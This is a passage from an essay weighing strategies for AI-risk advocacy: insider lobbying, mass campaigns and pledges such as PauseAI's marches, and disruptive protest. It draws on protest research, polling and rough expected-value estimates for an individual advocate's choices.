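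One person can still influence a parliament. Samuel Buteau, working alone on ControlAI's Canadian campaign, brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence.

### Has courting insiders failed?

Quiet influence has won policy changes, but several have proved fragile. Transformer credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has since delayed parts of the act. A policy that depends on a sympathetic official may not survive if that official loses an election or changes jobs.

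A more serious complaint is that persuasion has made things worse. Some of the people who took the danger most seriously went on to found AI companies, each with a reason why theirs would be the safe one. According to Transformer, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned about the danger, helped motivate OpenAI's founders. An advocate who convinces a powerful person that AI will be enormously important can't control what that person does next. Segerie accepts some of this, but argues that awareness backfires when advocates have nothing specific to ask for, and that they now have several requests ready. Specific requests should help with politicians, who can vote for a bill, but less with investors, who can make money by investing in the technology they were warned about.

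Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argued that quiet influence could no longer work because researchers, politicians and heavy social media users had made up their minds, and no further paper or briefing would persuade them otherwise. He wanted advocates to turn to the general public, most of whom had not yet heard the argument.

Ruthenis's forecast about insiders has held up poorly. Segerie reports that the number of members of Congress who talk about AGI or loss of control has doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. The employees' letter that Nolan reported also suggests that many insiders were still open to persuasion, or at least willing to say publicly what they already thought. Ruthenis was more accurate about policy, since the administration he had given up on still preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

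Even measuring how many insiders have heard the argument is hard. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used an AI model to check every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control in some form. Segerie rechecked the submissions his own tool had flagged and found about nine that mentioned extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. So the idea of losing control of AI has spread further than his first search suggested, but the idea that this could end humanity has hardly spread.

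### Building public support

A mass campaign turns vague worry into letters, votes and street protests that politicians can count. Sceptics reply that public opinion rarely moves policy on technical subjects, because few voters choose a candidate based on them. The best-known support for this view comes from a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for the preferences of rich Americans and organised interest groups. Critics pointed out that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the two groups.

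Mass campaigning could still work even if Gilens and Page are right, because organised groups did have an effect in their data, and a campaign tries to turn unorganised worry into an organised group. AI companies have already organised. For example, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never match that kind of power unless they ally with large groups of voters.

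The public is already worried about AI, but most people worry about other things more. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 47% of Americans expected AI to harm society, up from 34% six months earlier. Yet only about 1% named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. In July 2026, Segerie thought this was changing fast, and events that autumn seem to support his view.

Interest doesn't easily become attendance, though. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The group then called a march for 21 November. Its director, Miller, forecast that it would be the largest AI safety demonstration in the world "by a substantial margin" (*Joseph Miller's quick takes*). *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) and Yeni Şafak both put the turnout in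 the hundreds. More than 300 had marched in February. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, fewer than one in twenty of the new supporters came, and it is unclear whether the march was much larger than February's.

That is still a lot of growth since the group's first protest in 2023, when Miller and one other campaigner stood outside Google DeepMind's office.

### What disruption did for other movements

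Disruptive protest is the hardest of the three strategies to defend by its direct results, as Stop AI's blockades showed. Its defenders rely on indirect effects, such as publicity and the radical flank effect, in which radical groups help moderate ones. Social scientists have tested how disruption affects public support, mostly for climate and animal rights causes.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about or watched protests and then rated the movement. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Trump, and the extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalising property. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme in all six experiments, and in five they also became less favourable to its central cause. The effect was largely the same regardless of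 people's prior views on the issue. People saw the extreme actions as immoral and felt they had less in common with the protesters.

Two years later, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement. Its description stayed the same, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group looked less extreme by comparison and people supported it more. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

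Willer and Feinberg worked on both papers, and the results are compatible. The first paper's experiments measured support for the group that caused the disruption and for its cause, while the second's measured support for a different, more moderate group. A movement's radicals can therefore lose sympathy while its moderates gain support.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group, climbed structures above the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic over several days. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people before the protests and again afterwards. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

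That is a small change, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that month. Friends of the Earth was already widely known, which may be why people could tell it apart from the protesters on the motorway.

Cathy Rogers, who worked on that study for the research group Social Change Lab, gave Transformer another British example, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group, which later said that it had failed. In its research, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Rogers also warned that a radical wing can harm a whole movement, particularly if it turns violent.

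The finding about lost support probably applies to AI too, because it held across very different causes. The benefit to moderates is less certain. Participants in the experiments read about both groups and could compare them, but most people who see an AI protester on the news have never heard of ControlAI or PauseAI. Because the groups share a reputation, the harm is likely to come first, and the benefit only once the moderate groups are well known.

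A moderate group also has to offer newly interested people something to support. Insulation campaigners could offer ministers a specific programme. AI advocates now have bills and a draft treaty to offer, so they are better placed than they were in 2023.

### The 3.5% figure

Campaigners often quote the political scientist Erica Chenoweth as saying that no movement has failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part. That would be about 12 million people in the United States and 2.4 million in Britain.

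Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on several hundred campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including each one's peak participation. In their data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded about half the time and violent ones about a quarter, and every campaign that passed 3.5% of the population succeeded. Chenoweth has since noted that at least two campaigns failed after passing that mark, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, and that most successful campaigns never reached it. Chenoweth also warns that the figure describes the past, so a movement that chases it could neglect the organising that produced such large turnouts.

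The campaigns in the data were also trying to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. A population can do those things by refusing to cooperate, because rulers need workers, soldiers and taxpayers to obey them. Nobody has shown that the figure applies to changing a policy, let alone to securing a treaty. A treaty on superintelligence needs the agreement of at least the United States and China, and protests by 12 million Americans would put no direct pressure on the Chinese government.

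The 3.5% figure, about 2.4 million people, is also not within reach soon. It is 8,000 times a London turnout of 300. PauseAI UK's organisers have reported that attendance doubles roughly every seven months. If that continued without a break from February 2026, they would pass 3.5% in about seven and a half years, and many of them expect superintelligence before then.

The number of participants matters here too, and most participants are people who won't risk arrest. Blockades therefore have a drawback that is easy to miss, since each one gives cautious people the impression that the movement isn't for them.

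### Promising to act if enough others do

Many people would join a large protest but not a small one. In the 1970s the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this can affect turnout. In his example, one person in a crowd of 100 will march alone, another will march if one person already is, another if two are, and so on up to 99. The first marcher draws in the second, who draws in the third, until all 100 are marching. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first marcher walks alone, even though the two crowds hold almost identical opinions.

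Ruthenis used a version of this model to argue that PauseAI was protesting too early. He thought that when few people are ready to join, a small protest only leads the public to see people worried about AI as a fringe group. A PauseAI organiser replied that large protests nearly always grow out of small ones. Others in the discussion recalled protests in Germany that became large with hardly any build-up, though these drew on a long tradition of environmental protest.

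In a conditional pledge, people promise to act only if enough others make the same promise, so nobody has to go first. In Granovetter's second crowd, all 100 people would turn out if they knew that the other 99 were coming, and a pledge would let them find that out in advance.

The largest attempt at mass campaigning in AI risk advocacy is a planned march in Washington, DC, for an international treaty banning superintelligence. It grew out of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, people pledge to attend if 100,000 others do, and the organisers will set a date only when they reach that number. They explain on the site's *March to Stop Superintelligence* page that a large march can be powerful, but a small one can send the wrong message. By 31 May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 people who had asked for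 updates. In August MIRI was still inviting people to pledge on the same terms. The May count predates the autumn's surge of interest, so the total may be higher now.

The pledge has a good deal in its favour as a long shot. Signing takes half a minute, and if the march never happens, nobody has travelled for nothing. The number of signatures is also an early result that anyone can check. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*, the page's designer asked for signatures when the count was 711, because he guessed that people would start to take the idea seriously at around 1,000. The count has since passed 1,000 without any visible rush to sign.

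Readers disputed the threshold. One proposed starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, where many supporters live, and pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a first big rally made people feel safe enough to join a bigger one. Another noted that Greta Thunberg began alone. The designer answered that a march of 10,000 would take nearly as much work as one of 100,000, including favours from famous people that the organisers could ask for only once. He also thought tired supporters would agree more readily to one big event than to a series.

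A single high threshold also hides how many people would join a smaller march. Suppose 3,000 people pledge. A thousand of them would come to a march of 1,000, another 1,500 would come to one of 2,500, and the other 500 would come only to one of 100,000. A march of 2,500 is possible, but organizers can't learn this from a page that offers only the 100,000 threshold. Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, avoided this problem when he invited company employees to sign a statement against superintelligence. Anyone who feared trouble at work could offer to sign if enough colleagues did, and could choose how many.

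People also break promises that are easy to make. One reader said that on most days of the year he could not travel to a march at a month's notice. If a quarter of those who pledged turned up, 100,000 pledges would produce 25,000 marchers, a respectable crowd but much smaller than the one they had promised each other.

Companies can make conditional pledges as well. In July 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's to repeat a demand from the 2025 hunger strikes, that each company commit to pausing if all the others credibly do. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan said that he joined because the demand was so precise, and that he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general. The weakness of such a pledge is that a single company in any country can release all the others by refusing.

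### Extinction or jobs?

Campaigners also have to choose what to talk about. Most AI risk advocates are motivated by the risk of extinction, but a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found that it came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. People worried more about jobs, children's safety, surveillance and data centres.

John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to appeal to parents and people living near data centres, and let them discover the larger danger from there. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a broad movement will instead win popular laws, such as bans on new data centres, and drop extinction along the way. He also fears that it would use up the field's two best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's mild support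 for regulation.

One PauseAI organiser spent about a year working on the theory that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, then abandoned it. A Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns on copyright did little better. This is one organiser's account of a few attempts, but it counts against the assumption that groups already angry about AI are easy for AI risk advocates to recruit.

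There is still little experimental evidence on messages about AI risk. Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, including a list of worried experts and a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. The differences between the texts were no larger than chance could explain, but with 25 readers per text, the study could have detected only a large difference. The 79% is probably too high, because people often tell researchers that a text moved them and Wilson had no comparison group that read something unrelated.

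Groups with different concerns can find it hard to campaign together. PauseAI shared its London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on harms AI is already causing. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, an attender who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but otherwise likes AI, described mixed feelings about the joint march. That November PauseAI UK called its own event the March Against AI Extinction. Pull the Plug arranged a separate march for 5 December, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but not extinction. The two marches were two weeks apart in the same city and both set off from near the BBC, so comparing their turnouts would be a rough test of which message draws more people.

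The better message depends on what the advocate is asking for. Rules that make developers report incidents or pay for damage help with both present harms and extinction risk, so a campaign for them can lead with whatever worries the listener most. One of Segerie's readers suggested covering both by saying that developers don't know how to make their systems behave, which is why a chatbot can be racist today and a far more capable system could be deadly. A treaty to halt superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence is dangerous. A statesperson who sponsored one because of job losses would be unable to justify its strict training limits to other governments. The treaty campaign therefore has to lead with extinction, even though that subject is less popular.

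### Keeping AI from becoming one party's issue

Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that his movement must keep its cause from dividing the American parties the way climate change did. A treaty would almost certainly need support from both parties, because the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, which neither party is likely to have alone. A president can sign an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can withdraw from it.

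So far the issue is fairly balanced between the parties. Of the 39 members of Congress who had discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, 18 were Republicans and 21 were Democrats. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden, both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In a poll that the declaration's organisers published, 77% of voters agreed that AI must stay under human control.

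Other factors divide the issue along party lines. Trump opposes strong rules, so Republicans who want them have to disagree with their own president. The message that billionaires are imposing AI on everyone else appeals most easily to the left, where Senator Bernie Sanders has taken it up. Segerie dismisses the worry that advocacy might make AI policy partisan, saying it already is. His own figures from Congress suggest that some bipartisan support remains and could be lost.

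Mass campaigning carries the most risk here, because a large movement can't choose who speaks in its name. Quiet influence carries less, because advocates can tailor a private briefing to its listener. But if they tell each party something different, that tends to become public eventually.

### The strategies compared

The entries below are rough judgements from the evidence in this section and the earlier ones. They describe what one more person would add.

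| | Quiet influence | Mass campaigning | Disruptive protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of making a difference | Small, but several times higher with proven access | Very small for one volunteer, higher for a good organiser | Very small, and mostly indirect |
| Size of gain | Anything from one clause in a law to a treaty | Could make a treaty politically possible and hard to reverse | Attention, and perhaps support for moderate groups |
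| Possible harm to others | A bad meeting closes doors, and a convinced insider may join the race | Drift to other demands, or capture by one party | Lower support for the cause, and damage to groups that took no part |
| What is learned early | Within months, whether officials agree to meet and speak out | Within weeks, sign-ups and turnout, but nothing about policy | Within days, press coverage, but nothing about opinion without a survey |
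| What the movement already has enough of | Researchers, probably, but not people who meet officials | Worried people, but not local organisers | Small symbolic protests, but not evidence of their effects |

Disruptive protest is the worst of the three options, mainly because it harms moderate groups that never agreed to it, while its benefit depends on those groups being well known. This ranking could change if the moderate groups became well known, or if a government ignored a very large peaceful movement for years.

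### The next person's best effort

*You should come to the AI protest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that insiders need outside pressure before their companies and governments will give them what they need to make AI safe. Protesters also need insiders, because a crowd outside a ministry achieves little if nobody inside has a draft law ready.

The treaty campaign shows how quiet influence and mass campaigning depend on each other. It was worth about 8.5 in a million in a favourable political climate and 0.09 in a hostile one, with each climate equally likely. A mass movement that raised the chance of a favourable climate from 50% to 60% would add about 0.84 in a million to the campaign's value, and would do more good if other campaigns also needed that climate. If nobody was approaching governments, the better climate would do much less good.

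The same long shot can be the best use of two years in one movement and a poor one in another. Suppose first that policy organisations are four times as large as when the advocate estimated the value of the job. A treaty text exists, experts can explain how to inspect AI chips, and nobody is approaching the statesperson. If 1% more policy staff always adds the same amount, one more person in a policy job is now worth a quarter as much as before, or 0.25 in a million. The campaign is still worth 4.3 in a million. Even on the sceptic's figure of 0.7, it is now worth more than the job, which was previously worth 1.

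Now suppose a former foreign minister is already approaching the same statesperson and has a 60% chance of a serious hearing. The minister's attempt would be worth about 26 in a million if a treaty text were ready. But nobody has written one, which lowers the chance that sponsorship leads to a treaty from 20% to 5% and the value of the attempt to about 6.5 in a million.

- If the advocate also campaigns, the effort matters only in the 40% of cases where the former minister gets no hearing, and it suffers from the same missing text. It is worth 4.3 × 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.43 in a million.
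- If the advocate takes the policy job and joins nine others in writing the text, the ten of them restore the missing 19.5 in a million. That is about 2 each.

The long shot is now worth less than a quarter as much as the alternative, although the advocate's own skills and access haven't changed. The advocate could easily miss this, because a former minister's private approach won't appear in the news. Before starting, the advocate should ask the policy groups which jobs they have been unable to fill and who else is talking to the statesperson's office.
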